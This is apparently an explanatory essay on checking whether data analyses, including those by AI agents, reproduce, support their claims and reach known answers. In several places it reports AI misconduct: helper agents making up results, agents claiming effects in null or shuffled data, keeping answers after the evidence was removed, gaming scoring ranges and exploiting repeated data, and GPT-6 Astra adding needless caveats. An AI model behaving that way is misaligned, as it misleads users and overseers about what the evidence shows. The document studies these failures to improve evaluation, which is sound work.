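The analyst's code should reproduce the submitted numbers when someone runs it again on the same data. A program can check this, and the answer is rarely in doubt if the analyst shared the data, the code, the software versions and any random seeds. But a rerun repeats every mistake, so the economists who counted people with no military service as veterans would have got the same estimate each time.

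The text should report the numbers that the code produced. A program can check this by comparing the figures and signs in a report with those in the output, which is easy for tables and harder for prose. In prose, the program would have to work out that "almost a fifth less" refers to a gap of 18%, and that this is the gap in average pay, not another 18% in the output.

A quotation can also be accurate and still not support the claim it is attached to. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, had 14 models answer 222 questions about medical guidelines and attach to each claim a passage copied word for word from the guideline. A program checked that the passage was in the guideline, and a judge model then decided whether it supported the claim. Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37%. Nearly all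 the other claims had partial support. When the researchers looked for better passages in the guideline sections the model had read, the share with full support rose to 85%. Most of the claims therefore followed from the guidelines, but the model had quoted too little for a reader to confirm them.

The analysis should address the stated estimand, which is the quantity the analyst set out to estimate. To check this, a person or a judge model has to read the code, work out what quantity it estimates and compare the two. Huntington-Klein and Portner found many departures from their instructions this way. The check works only if the analyst stated an estimand, and most of the football teams did not state one in their reports.

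Analysts should disclose their choices. A checker can compare the decisions in the code with those in the write-up, as Balaji and colleagues did for the football analyses. The number of omissions they found depended on which model read the reports, so the method is better for giving a person a list of probable omissions than for counting them.

Each claim should also match the result behind it in direction, size, scope and causal wording. A claim has evidential support if the reported results establish it as strongly and as broadly as the analyst states it. Deciding whether they do usually takes judgement, because the same number can support one claim but not another.

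### Four claims about the payroll

Suppose an analyst has the complete payroll and reports average pay for women and men, both overall and within each grade. Some of the conclusions she could draw are much better supported than others.

| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Women earn 8,000 less on average | Supported | The averages are 36,000 and 44,000 |
| Women earn less than men in the same grade | Contradicted | The gap is zero in both grades |
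| The firm pays fairly | Overstated | Equal pay within grades shows only that the firm pays staff in the same grade equally |
| Managers pass women over for promotion | Not tested | The payroll does not record who applied for promotion or who got it |

The verdicts describe how a claim relates to the evidence, not whether the claim is true. Managers at the firm may well pass women over for promotion, and the analyst could check promotion records to find out, but her results provide no evidence either way.

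Small changes in wording can change whether the evidence supports a conclusion. "Women at firms like this one earn 8,000 less" generalizes beyond a single payroll, and "Women earn 8,000 less because of their sex" adds a cause that the averages cannot establish. Whether the evidence supports "the firm pays fairly" depends on what "fairly" means. Someone who thinks fair pay just means equal pay within grades would call the claim supported, so a checker should ask the analyst to define the word before judging her conclusion unsupported.

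### What the checks leave open

One analyst can report the gap of 8,000 and another can report no gap within grades, and both can pass all five checks. Their code runs, their numbers match, and each estimates what they said they would estimate. Passing the checks doesn't establish which comparison a reader should prefer.

The checks also cannot determine why a result occurred. If an analyst explains why men hold most of the senior jobs, a checker can object that the payroll data do not establish that explanation, but would need more evidence to find the right one.

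A checker also cannot say how much the result matters. Whether a gap of 8,000 justifies action depends on what the reader wants from the firm. A trade union and a shareholder might accept every sentence in the same report but disagree about whether the firm should act.

### How well judge models agree with people

Programs can handle reruns and most numerical comparisons, but a person or a judge model has to decide whether a sentence overstates a result. Judge models are much cheaper than people, so it matters how often the two agree.

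In *RIGOURATE*, James, Xiao and colleagues (2026) built a checker for exaggeration in machine-learning papers. They collected 872 papers from two leading conferences. A panel of eight language models picked out 10,641 claims from the abstracts and introductions, then searched the rest of each paper for relevant passages, tables and figures. The models scored each claim from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated), once from the paper alone and again with each of its peer reviews. Adding a review raised the score by 0.028 on average.

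Two people with doctoral-level training each rated 30 of the claims on a five-point scale. Their agreement with the models' scores was 0.62 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. James and colleagues call this substantial, but Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, advised against drawing even tentative conclusions from values below 0.667.

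James and colleagues then trained smaller models to predict the panel's average score. The best one was off by 0.15 on average on a scale from 0 to 1. Since the panel's scores came from other language models, this error measures how well the model imitates the panel. Only the small human study connects the scores to people's judgement.

James and colleagues also rewrote one claim from a published paper in several ways while keeping the evidence the same. A version that began "our observations suggest" and described one influence among several scored 0.1. A version with the words "formally prove" scored 0.85, because the paper contained experiments and plots but no proof. They say that a high score should prompt closer review by a person, not rejection.

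Chen, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Stateful Discovery*, scored claims that came directly from data analysis. They gave AI agents 40 datasets without a question and told them to report whatever findings the data supported. A judge model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, read each claim next to the output of the code behind it and rated its evidential support:

| Score | What it means |
|---|---|
| 5 | The evidence strongly supports the claim, and the reasoning is sound |
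| 4 | The core conclusion holds, with minor gaps |
| 3 | The general direction holds, but the data only partly justify some inferences |
| 2 | The evidence is weak, or the claim goes far beyond it |
| 1 | The evidence contradicts the claim, or there is none |

On this scale, "women earn less than men in the same grade" and "managers pass women over for promotion" would both get 1, although the payroll data contradict the first and provide no evidence about the second. To teach a model the difference, a developer would need separate labels for refuted claims and claims the data can't test.

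The judge also rated each claim's discovery value, meaning how much it added to a simple first analysis of the same data. Two people with backgrounds in statistics and biology scored 120 claims on each scale.

| | Support: two people | Support: judge and people's average | Value: two people | Value: judge and people's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores within one point | 96.6% | 86.4% | 98.3% | 91.7% |
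| Average difference (points) | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.62 |
| Rank correlation | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.78 |

The judge agreed with people less than people agreed with each other. Agreement within one point is also a lenient test, since a judge that gave every claim a 4 would pass whenever people gave a 3, 4 or 5. Chen, Liu and Yang propose using the judge to compare the average scores of whole systems, where many of its errors will cancel out. It is less suitable for assessing a single claim.

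The judge saw the code's output but may not have seen errors in the code. If a coding error dropped all the senior women from the invented payroll, the output would show a gap of 14,000, and the claim "women earn 14,000 less on average" would deserve a 5. A support score is therefore only useful alongside a check of the analysis.

A judge also needs to see the right evidence. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how models revise papers, used a language model to give 482 claims labels such as "supported" and "overstated". The model was given only a sheet that listed each paper's method and results. Two PhD students labelled 40 of the same claims. They agreed with the model on 9 of the 12 claims it had labelled supported, but on none of the 12 it had labelled overstated. Liao and colleagues drew no conclusions from the model's labels.

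### Claims that say too little

An analyst can avoid overstatement by making only trivial claims, such as "The payroll lists 200 people." Among the systems that Chen, Liu and Yang compared, OpenEvolve had the highest average score for support (4.78) and the lowest for discovery value (1.44). Of its 351 claims, 74 only reported that certain data were available or in a certain format, and most of the rest were simple associations or summaries.

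An analyst can also weaken a claim with unsupported caveats. Liao and colleagues asked 12 models to rewrite 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers that predate ChatGPT. When asked to make a paragraph hold up under peer review, OpenAI's models from GPT-5.5 onwards added clearly more unsupported qualifications than the authors had written. GPT-6 Astra added the most. It weakened or narrowed 38% of the authors' claims and retracted 8%, while the other models almost never retracted one. When asked only to polish the paragraph, none of the 12 models added such qualifications.

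Some of GPT-6 Astra's retreats may have been justified, since authors do exaggerate. To find out, two other PhD students read the full papers and examined 58 claims, most of which the model appeared to have retracted when told to address a reviewer's likely concerns. They did not know which model had done the rewriting. They gave each claim one of four labels:

- supported, if the results establish it as stated
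- overstated, if they establish only a weaker form
- contradicted, if they refute it
- interpretation, if it explains a result and the results neither establish nor refute it

The four payroll claims, in the order of the earlier table, would get the labels supported, contradicted, overstated and interpretation. The students' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (another scale on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), ranged from 0.68 to 0.83 across the different judgements.

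Both students considered all 20 changes to overstated or contradicted claims justified, and all four changes to supported claims unnecessary. Their judgments of the 15 changes to interpretations were less clear-cut, with both calling six justified and four unnecessary. This fits the idea that explanations are harder to check than statements about the results, though the numbers are small.

The added qualifications did worse. The students looked at 60 of them, from three models, and agreed that 36 were redundant (not wrong, but telling a careful reader nothing new), 16 were justified and three were wrong.

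Two AI reviewers still favored the qualifications. They gave higher scores to paragraphs that a model had rewritten to address a reviewer's concerns than to paragraphs it had only polished. When Liao and colleagues had another model delete only the qualifications, the average overall score fell by 0.82 on a ten-point scale, and the soundness score fell by 1.12. Part of the drop may reflect the loss of useful content, since some of the qualifications were justified. Four human readers, who each saw only one version of any GPT-6 Astra paragraph, rated the rewritten versions harder to read on average than the polished ones.

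A judge model that looks for overstatement may therefore favour a sentence such as "women earn 8,000 less on average, although this comparison alone does not establish a gap in other years". The caveat is true but unnecessary, because nobody had claimed anything about other years.

### Evidence that the report leaves out

A claim may match the result an analyst cites and still misrepresent her results as a whole. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, studied this in AI systems that read many documents and write a report with citations. They call it smoothing when a conclusion is more decisive than the cited documents allow.

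Their checker extracts the main conclusions from a report. One agent then searches all of the cited documents for evidence for each conclusion, and another searches them for evidence against it or conditions that limit it. The checker groups the evidence by topic, and a judge model scores the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5.

One report concluded that generating images piece by piece, much as a language model generates words, looked more promising than a rival technique, diffusion. One of the papers it cited reported that people preferred images from its piece-by-piece model to those from a diffusion model. But in a table in the same paper, the diffusion model scored higher on an automatic test. A checker that looked only for supporting evidence would have accepted the conclusion.

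The checker found smoothing in all seven systems on all four sets of questions. GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol, both with web search, did best, but still scored 3 or more on about 23% to 32% of their conclusions, depending on the question set. Gemini Deep Research scored 3 or more on 85% to 93%. Language models extract the conclusions, gather the evidence and give the scores, so an error at any step could change the figures. The large difference between systems is probably more reliable than the exact percentages.

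The same two-sided search would work on an analyst's own results. If an analyst ran the eight specifications for the invented payroll but wrote only "women earn less", citing the figure of 8,000, the claim would pass a check against that figure. A search for contrary evidence would turn up the four specifications with no gap.

Sometimes an analyst has no contrary evidence because they never looked for it. Justin Bronder, an independent researcher, tested for this with small invented tables in *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026). In each task, a model had to decide whether exactly one of five candidates met a set of rules, but one relevant value was missing. The instructions said that missing meant unknown, and the model could look up the value with a single tool call.

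Bronder's program detects an unsupported answer without knowing the missing value. It fills the gap with each possible value and works out the correct answer each time. If the answers differ, the visible table isn't enough to determine which is correct, and a model that names a candidate without looking up the missing value has made an unsupported claim. Qwen3-32B did this in 33 of 512 responses.

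Bronder then resumed each of the 33 conversations from the point where the model had answered. The model withdrew its answer in all 33 cases when the tool returned a value that ruled it out, and kept it in all 33 when the value confirmed it. When the tool replied without a value, the model kept all its answers, so another turn alone was not enough to change them.

An unsupported answer can be right by luck. In an earlier experiment with 64 such tasks, the model gave 21 unsupported answers, 11 of which were correct. Rewarding correct answers would have rewarded those 11 guesses, while checking for support would have flagged all 21. Looking up the missing value corrected the 10 wrong answers and left the other 11 unchanged.

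These are artificial tasks, and the failure may be rare elsewhere. A second model, Gemma 4, looked up the value in all 512 of its responses and so made no unsupported claims. But trying out possible values for missing data also works on ordinary datasets. If the firm has lost the records of 20 men, the average pay gap is 5,200 if all of them are junior and 9,200 if all of them are senior. The incomplete payroll therefore supports "Women earn less on average" but not "Women earn 8,000 less", which is true only if 14 of the 20 men are senior. Real datasets may have too many possible values to try one by one, so the analyst has to work out the extremes instead.

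### Two papers that reproduced and still failed

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model use. The agent had to write a paper good enough for a leading conference, and researchers who had written the original paper then reviewed the agent's version.

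One question was whether changing a language model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, could control its personality traits. The other was how to detect that a model that makes predictions from tables has become less accurate on new data.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired failing servers, ran hundreds of experiments and supplied code that reproduced their results. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the papers hid or misrepresented experiments. Helper agents made up or misreported results five times, but the main agents, which had been told to double-check this work, caught every case. The papers would probably have passed a check that reran the code and compared its output with their numbers.

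The reviewers still rejected both. The paper on personality traits got 2 out of 6 and the paper on the detector got 1. A check could have caught some of their objections:

| Objection | Paper | Could a check catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| After a few signals failed, the agent concluded that no signal of that kind could work | Detector | Yes, because the claim is much broader than the results |
| The main text and an appendix describe different versions of the method | Detector | Yes, by comparing both with the code |
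| The agent measured a trait by counting words typical of that trait, after training the model on texts full of them | Traits | Partly, because a judge can question whether the measure fits the estimand |
| The agent seemed to pick five traits by hand, and the results did not extend to ten | Traits | Partly, because a check can limit the claim to five traits but cannot choose better ones |
| The agent wrote its own version of a rival method when the original code was public | Detector | Partly, because someone can run both versions and compare them |
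| The method closely resembled earlier work | Detector | No, because this needs a comparison with the literature |
| The method did no better than a comparable existing one and had no clear use | Traits | No, because this concerns the value of the result |

Both reviewers also found the writing hard to follow. David Africa, who reviewed the paper on traits, said its heavy hedging often obscured what the agent had done and found.

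The agents already had warnings about several of these problems. They could send drafts to AI reviewers, and the reviewer that judged only the finished paper never recommended acceptance. In its last review of the detector paper, it objected that six failed signals did not prove the general conclusion, which was also the human reviewer's main complaint. But the reviewers listed such objections among many minor ones, and the agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of looking for a better approach. These systems were evidently better at detecting flaws than at deciding what to do about them.

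This study covers two papers, and the reviewers knew an AI had written them. The reviewers had also spent months on their own answers, so they may have favoured their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol and found similar failures, including too little data to support the conclusions and no new contribution.

Viet Nguyen reviewed the detector paper and gave it the lowest possible score, though he praised its honesty and its thorough account of its limitations. Checking whether the conclusion went beyond the evidence would have narrowed it from "no signal of this kind works" to "these six signals did not work". Nguyen already knew from his own research that such signals fail.

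## Scoring analysts on data whose answer is known

Unlike Nguyen, people who check a data analysis rarely know the answer already, because analysts usually study open questions. Organisers can know the answer if they create the data themselves or hold some of it back. They can then score a conclusion as right or wrong, not only as well or badly supported.

### Memory researchers and unlabelled data

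In a blinded inference study, analysts interpret data whose true answer only the organisers know. *Assessing Theoretical Conclusions With Blinded Inference to Investigate a Potential Inference Crisis* (Starns, Cataldo and colleagues, 2019) reports one in which the analysts were researchers who study recognition memory, the ability to tell whether you have seen something before.

The organisers first ran a memory experiment in which 459 online volunteers each studied 50 words, then looked at 100 words and said which ones they had studied. Some volunteers saw each word once and others saw it two or three times, which improves memory. The organisers also told some to take particular care not to miss a studied word, and others not to claim a word they hadn't studied. These instructions change how readily people say "yes" without changing how well they remember. The distinction matters because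 older people who recognise fewer words than younger people may have worse memories or may just be more reluctant to say yes. Researchers have had methods for separating memory from willingness to say yes for nearly 70 years.

The organisers used the results to build seven small datasets, each comparing two unlabelled groups of about 25 volunteers. The 27 contributors, some of them teams, had all published on recognition memory, and the lead contributors had held doctorates for an average of 14.7 years. The contributors estimated the probability that the two groups in each dataset had seen the words a different number of times.

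They were right 68% of the time. Someone who always answered "different" would have been right 57% of the time, because the groups did differ in four of the seven datasets. Two of the datasets show why some were harder than others:

| | Studied words recognised | New words wrongly recognised | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset F, first group | 81.2% | 28.7% | 52.5 points |
| Dataset F, second group | 93.5% | 16.4% | 77.1 points |
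| Dataset A, first group | 87.3% | 23.9% | 63.4 points |
| Dataset A, second group | 87.5% | 12.6% | 74.9 points |

In dataset F, the first group had seen each word once and the second group three times, and most contributors thought that the groups had seen the words a different number of times. In dataset A, both groups had seen each word three times and only the instructions differed, although the second group seems to have remembered better. The contributors' answers for dataset A were spread almost evenly between 0% and 100%.

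Even a sound method will sometimes fail on small samples, so Starns and colleagues simulated the study many times and analysed the results with a method they knew to be valid. It got at least five of the seven answers right in 90% of the simulations, while nearly half of the contributors got fewer than five right. The same method got six right on the actual datasets, so those datasets were not unusually misleading.

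The organisers also scored the contributors' confidence with the Brier score, which squares the distance between a stated probability and the truth. If the groups did not differ, an analyst who put the probability of a difference at 90% is penalised 0.81, one who said 50% is penalised 0.25 and one who said 10% is penalised 0.01. One contributor answered 50% for every dataset, which amounts to saying "I don't know", and about a third of the others scored worse.

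Fourteen contributors tried again after also receiving data on how sure each volunteer had been, which in theory makes the problem easier. The largest changes in their scores were declines. Technique did not explain who did well, since the same techniques appeared near the top and the bottom of the ranking.

In the football study, the spread of answers might have come entirely from defensible readings of the question. The memory researchers, however, all answered the same question about what the organisers had done, and many were confident in wrong answers.

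### When experts dispute the answer key

Dutilh, Annis and colleagues (2018), in *The Quality of Response Time Data Inference*, ran an earlier study of this kind. Twenty students judged whether clouds of dots were moving left or right. The organisers varied how hard the direction was to see, whether they told the students to be fast or accurate, and how often the dots moved each way. These changes were meant to affect how easily the students processed the dots, how cautious they were, and how biased they were towards one answer.

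Seventeen teams analysed 14 datasets, each comparing two conditions. For each dataset, they judged whether the conditions differed in ease, caution, bias, and the time spent on anything other than deciding, such as pressing the button. The organisers had not tried to change the last of these. The teams were right 71% of the time on average, with scores from 62% to 84%. A team that answered "no difference" every time would have scored 52%.

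Before submitting their answers, some teams questioned what effect the instructions to be accurate would have. The organisers intended them to make students more cautious, but they might also make students try harder or take more care over pressing the button. Dutilh and colleagues therefore scored the teams' answers again under each of these assumptions. Most teams had used either a diffusion model, which keeps one running tally of evidence that moves towards one answer or the other, or an accumulator model, which keeps a separate tally for each answer.

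| Assumed effect of the instructions | Diffusion models, simple version | Diffusion models, full version | Accumulator models | No formal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caution only | 74% | 73% | 66% | 74% |
| Caution and ease (11 datasets) | 78% | 77% | 76% | 84% |
| Caution and time to respond | 83% | 78% | 56% | 66% |

The accumulator models do almost as well as the diffusion models under one answer key and far worse under another. The organisers knew what they had told the students, but not how it affected the students' thinking. Starns and colleagues recommend asking analysts only about what the organisers did, as they had done with the number of repetitions.

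Scoring analysts against a known answer does not guarantee a fair test. In three of Dutilh's datasets, most teams failed to detect a bias that the organisers had tried to create. When the organisers checked the students' behaviour, they found no sign of the bias in those who were trying to be accurate. A team that reported no difference was therefore wrong according to the answer key, even though it had described the data correctly.

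### Data with no effect

An organiser can also give analysts data that contain no effect and count how often they find one. An analyst who applies the usual 5% threshold correctly should report an effect in about one in twenty of these datasets. Measuring this rate well takes hundreds of datasets, which AI analysts can work through far more easily than people can.

Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, gave AI agents simulated samples of 700 months of investment returns and eight variables that might predict them. The agents could build a forecasting model and then had to say whether it would beat a simple forecast, the average of all past returns. In 110 of the samples, none of the variables predicted returns, and in others one did so weakly.

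Four agents reported that they could beat the average in 16% to 44% of the samples with no predictability. A standard statistical test, corrected for the number of variables, gave a false positive in 8% of them. Liu then added a sentence to the instructions telling agents to claim success only if they would reject the hypothesis of no predictability at the 5% level, after correcting for every model they had tried. The table compares runs with and without this sentence for the three commercial agents. The last two columns cover samples in which one variable explained 1% of the variation in returns.

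| | False alarms, no rule | False alarms, 5% rule | Real effects found, no rule | Real effects found, 5% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% | 3% | 74% | 45% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 0% | 59% | 6% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 41% | 1% | 71% | 15% |

The rule nearly eliminated false alarms, but Sol and Terra also stopped finding most of the real effects. A test needs both data with real effects and data without them, because an agent could score perfectly on either kind alone by always giving the same answer.

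For a fair comparison, Liu loosened the statistical test until it raised as many false alarms as each agent. In the main experiment, Terra found 84% of the real effects, against 56% for the unadjusted test. The loosened test found about 87% when Liu calibrated it on new simulated samples and about 73% when he calibrated it on the samples the agents had seen. Neither figure differs clearly from Terra's, so Terra seems to have beaten the unadjusted test by claiming effects more readily, not by searching better. The fourth agent, the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, could hardly distinguish samples with an effect from those without, claiming success in 44% of the former and 40% of comparable samples of the latter.

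Another experiment tested how a hint in the instructions affects an agent's conclusions. Terra claimed success in 87% of samples when told that earlier research pointed to a real signal, compared with 34% when told that a signal was very unlikely. The other two commercial agents also shifted, by 29 and 40 points. Part of the shift may be reasonable, because an analyst should give some weight to earlier research. But the encouraging hint also produced more false alarms in samples with no effect.

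### Shuffling a real dataset

Instead of simulating data with no effect, organisers can shuffle real data to remove any effect. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) shuffled each column of real datasets separately. If someone did this to the invented payroll, a junior employee's row might show a salary of 50,000, and any remaining link between sex and pay would be due to chance.

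Rewolinski and colleagues used eleven datasets, each with a yes-or-no question. OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex analysed each dataset 100 times in its original form and 100 times after shuffling, scoring each answer from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). The runs differed in ways that should not matter to a good analyst, such as irrelevant extra columns or a statement that the user believed the answer was yes. The researchers accepted a positive conclusion only if the average score on the real data was clearly above 50 and the scores hardly overlapped with those on the shuffled data.

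Five datasets passed both checks. Another five failed both because the agent leaned towards no, which may well be the right answer. The remaining dataset, on schools, had an average score of 55.8, but its scores overlapped too much with those on shuffled data. A user who ran the agent only once could have received a yes for any of the eleven.

The agent sometimes reported a strong relationship even when the data had been shuffled. In some of these runs it misunderstood statistical significance, and in others it tried several tests and relied on the one with the lowest p-value.

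### Patterns planted for AI analysts

Rewolinski's group also replaced the outcome in each dataset with one they had generated from the other columns plus random noise. They set the strength of the true relationship by adjusting the noise. The agent's scores generally rose as the relationship got stronger, but they fell on two datasets, where the question was about a relationship in one direction and the true relationship ran in the other.

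Other researchers plant patterns in data and have an agent look for them without a question to guide it. *Autonomous Scientific Discovery via Iterative Meta-Reflection* (2026) tested a system called DiscoPER on pictures of coloured shapes, chosen so that knowledge of real species would not help. DiscoPER recovered three of the eight planted patterns. It often proposed correct patterns but could not confirm them because its tools for classifying the images were too noisy.

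*DISCERN* (2026) tests whether agents notice problems in real, public datasets and in their tools. Agents got perfect scores in 60.8% of the evaluations on data integrity, 34.2% of those on verifying an analysis, and 0.6% of those on generating and revising hypotheses. Some lost marks for rejecting sound data, an error that a test containing only flawed datasets would not detect. Others recognised a limitation but left it out of their conclusions.

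An agent may also get the planted answer right without using the data. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) removed or reversed the evidence that an answer depended on. Agents often noticed the change but kept their original answer, and they still received 77% of the benchmark's credit after the evidence was removed. A developer can detect this by giving agents two versions of a dataset with opposite answers, since an agent that gives the same answer to both must be wrong about one.

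### Predicting outcomes that nobody has seen

Organisers can also give analysts part of a real dataset, ask them to predict the rest, and compare the predictions with the actual results. In the Fragile Families Challenge, organised by the sociologist Matthew Salganik and others, 160 teams used data from a long-running study of families to predict six outcomes. The organisers withheld some of the results from the study's sixth wave. According to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, a paper on measuring predictive accuracy, some teams chose variables from theory and earlier research, while others started with as many variables as possible.

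Three of the outcomes were yes-or-no events: being laid off (21% of cases in the data the teams received), taking part in job training (23%) and eviction (6%). The organisers scored predictions by comparing their errors with those of a very simple guess:

score = 1 − (average squared error of the prediction) / (average squared error of predicting the overall rate for everyone)

Suppose that 6% of the withheld families were also evicted. Predicting a 6% chance for every family gives an average squared error of 0.0564 and a score of zero. Predicting that nobody will be evicted is right for 94% of families, but its average squared error is 0.06, so it scores about −0.06. A positive score therefore requires information about which families face eviction. The paper on predictive accuracy notes that scores are hard to compare between outcomes with very different rates.

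Predictions of this kind can be surprisingly inaccurate, even with modern machine learning. For *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024), Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock, Salganik and colleagues interviewed 40 families from the study to find out why. Some events probably leave no trace in earlier records. If a landlord decides to sell a building after the last interview, no method can find that in the data, and every team will miss the resulting eviction. Analysts who work from the same records can therefore agree with one another and all be wrong.

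### A good prediction without a correct explanation

At the invented firm, an analyst who knew everyone's grade could predict the withheld salaries of 50 employees without error. She would get the same score whether she thought managers pass women over for promotion or the men are senior because they joined earlier.

The two explanations make different predictions only if something changes. If the firm hid candidates' names from the people who decide on promotions, the share of women in senior jobs should rise under the first explanation but not under the second. *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (2026) combines mechanisms from published papers in 14 fields with real datasets, then scores an AI agent on whether its hypothesis predicts what happens under changed conditions that the agent has not seen.

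There is some evidence that AI agents are better at predicting than explaining. *EurekaBench* (2026) scored seven agents on the accuracy of their predictions and on the scientific insight that could be drawn from their proposed mechanisms. The best agents came close to the human reference in accuracy but scored much lower on insight. Some benchmarks therefore score the two separately. *DrugTargetWorld* (2026), which presents an artificial biobank for testing and training agents, describes one, CausaLab, that records whether an agent solves a prediction task and whether it recovers the underlying cause.

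A correct explanation may also predict badly. In Liu's simulations, the signal was so weak that even a real predictor could forecast the 360 withheld months less accurately than the historical average. Liu also replaced the agents' own verdicts with a fixed statistical test of their forecasts for those months. This kept false alarms to 5% or less but detected only 25% to 28% of the real effects.

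### From planted answers to disputed questions

Simulated data contain only the structure their author put in, though some of it may be there by accident. In an earlier version of Liu's experiment, the simulated returns were drawn from a limited pool of real ones, so the same sequences recurred. Some of Terra's models matched a sequence to an earlier occurrence and based their forecast on the month that had followed it. Testing on withheld months did not expose this, because the sequences recurred there too. Liu based the main results on a different simulation.

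In the later simulation, each sample contained at most one real predictor, which had a linear effect, and the statistical test examined that variable directly. An agent that was good at finding complicated relationships therefore had little chance to show it. Researchers can make artificial data messier, as in CausalGame, a benchmark that includes hidden causes, biased selection and measurement error, but they can include only complications they have thought of.

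Neither group of psychologists, nor Liu, nor Rewolinski's group tested whether the analysts who did best on known answers also did better on questions with a disputed estimand. The closest evidence, from Dutilh's study, is not encouraging. The best team there scored 84%, but it scored 68% when the organisers assumed that instructions to be accurate also affect the time people take to respond, and eight of the other 16 teams then beat it. Starns and colleagues caution against drawing general conclusions about scientific inference from their results, and say that each area of research needs its own test.

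The football records were one of the five datasets that passed both of Rewolinski's checks. The agent answered yes in 86% of its runs, and when three data scientists scored the 29 human teams' reports, 76% counted as yes. The agent was evidently responding to a real pattern, but shuffling the columns removes that pattern whether it comes from referees' prejudice, players' positions or how players behave. An agent could therefore pass whether it blamed prejudice or reported only an overall difference.

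## Rewards that allow more than one answer

Researchers can plant an answer in artificial data, but most real questions come without one, and some have several defensible answers. To train a model on such questions, a developer has to reward something other than agreement with one conclusion. Several groups have built rewards or scoring systems that do this, but few have used them to train a model on data analysis.

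### Credit for any defensible path

A developer can replace the single reference answer with a list of acceptable choices. *BLADE* (Gu, Shang et al., 2024) provides such a list for 12 datasets, including the football records. Several experts from a group of 11 independently analysed each dataset and recorded every decision. GPT-4 suggested further options, and the experts judged which decisions they could justify. They agreed with 75% to 80% of one another's decisions but only 13% to 27% of GPT-4's. The final list has 536 decisions.

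An agent submits the variables it considers relevant, code that prepares the data, and a statistical model. A program breaks the code into separate transformations and compares them with the experts' transformations, so two scripts that do the same things in a different order still match. An agent that makes a mistake late in the process keeps the credit for the earlier steps. GPT-4o judges whether two differently worded variables or models mean the same thing.

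The score is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of an agent's decisions that match accepted ones, and coverage, the share of accepted decisions that appear somewhere in ten runs. Suppose the experts accepted 20 decisions and an agent makes only one of them, the same one in every run. Its precision is 100% and its coverage is 5%, so its score is 9.5%. The 2024 language models that Gu and colleagues tested mostly ran basic analyses and also had low coverage, below 13% for statistical models and below 27% for data preparation.

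BLADE is a benchmark and would be harder to use as a reward. Training usually scores each attempt separately, but coverage depends on all ten runs together. A model rewarded only for precision would learn to repeat the safest analysis. A sound analysis that none of the experts thought of would get no reward. Gu and colleagues also left out the interpretation of results, so an agent could match the accepted decisions and then draw a conclusion that its own results contradict.

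One way to reward coverage is to ask for several answers in a single response. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to give three possible diagnoses for each patient and rewarded it for each one on the accepted list. Its coverage score was 0.79, against 0.62 for three separate answers from a model trained to give one. But its first diagnosis was right 42% of the time, against 50% for the single-answer model. A model could exploit this reward by submitting the same answer in different forms, so Puri and colleagues also rewarded distinct answers. In data analysis it is harder to tell whether two answers are distinct. An agent at the invented firm could present the same pay gap as two interpretations by reporting it once in annual pay and once in monthly pay.

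A list of choices does not suit quantities that can take any value. In *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied financial models, the spreadsheets analysts use to project a company's accounts and value its shares. They scored professionals' models against other professionals' models of the same company, treating one as the answer key. The median score was 0.33, meaning only a third of the quantities were close enough to count as correct. Pairs of analysts agreed 66% of the time on the risk-free interest rate, which they can look up, but only 13% of the time on the discount rate, which they use to convert future cash into today's value.

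Lu and colleagues score the discount rate against a range. A figure gets full marks if it is within 3.74 percentage points of the reference analyst's figure and between the 10th and 90th percentiles for the company's industry. An agent can meet both conditions by quoting a typical figure without studying the company. Multiples of half a percentage point made up 40% of the agents' discount rates, compared with 12% of the professionals'. When Lu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 146 selected runs, its valuation score rose by 8.4 points, its score for assumptions fell by 4.9 and its overall score barely changed. The gains were mostly on quantities scored against ranges. The model was trained on examples rather than by reinforcement learning, but rewarding the same scores would probably have a similar effect.

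### Credit for each step

A developer can also use a second model, called a process reward model, to score each step an agent takes. Such models have worked well in mathematics, but Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested three of them on data analysis in *Rewarding the Scientific Process* and found two weaknesses.

The reward models missed silent errors, in which code runs normally but gives a wrong result. In one case, an agent reported drawing a 5.5 km risk zone on a map, and the reward model accepted the step even though the zone was not in the image. The economists who counted people with no military service as veterans also made a silent error. The reward models penalised useful exploration, such as guessing a column name, getting an error message and then looking up the real name, even when the final answer was right. Using the models' scores to choose among several answers worked no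 better than a majority vote.

Qiu and colleagues built a process reward model called DataPRM that can run code to check a step. It gives 1 to a correct step, 0.5 to an error that the agent can recover from, and 0 to one that it cannot. Language models produced the training labels in stages:

- A large model attempted each question four times, and the researchers kept the question only if the answers were not all the same.
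- The same model labelled the steps and described the errors.
- People checked the reasoning behind the main types of error, which then served as examples in the labelling instructions.
- Another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, assigned the final scores.

In 100 spot checks, these scores matched human experts' scores 86% of the time. But keeping only questions with conflicting answers also favours questions with more than one defensible analysis. If the labelling model marks one of those analyses as an error, DataPRM will learn to penalise it.

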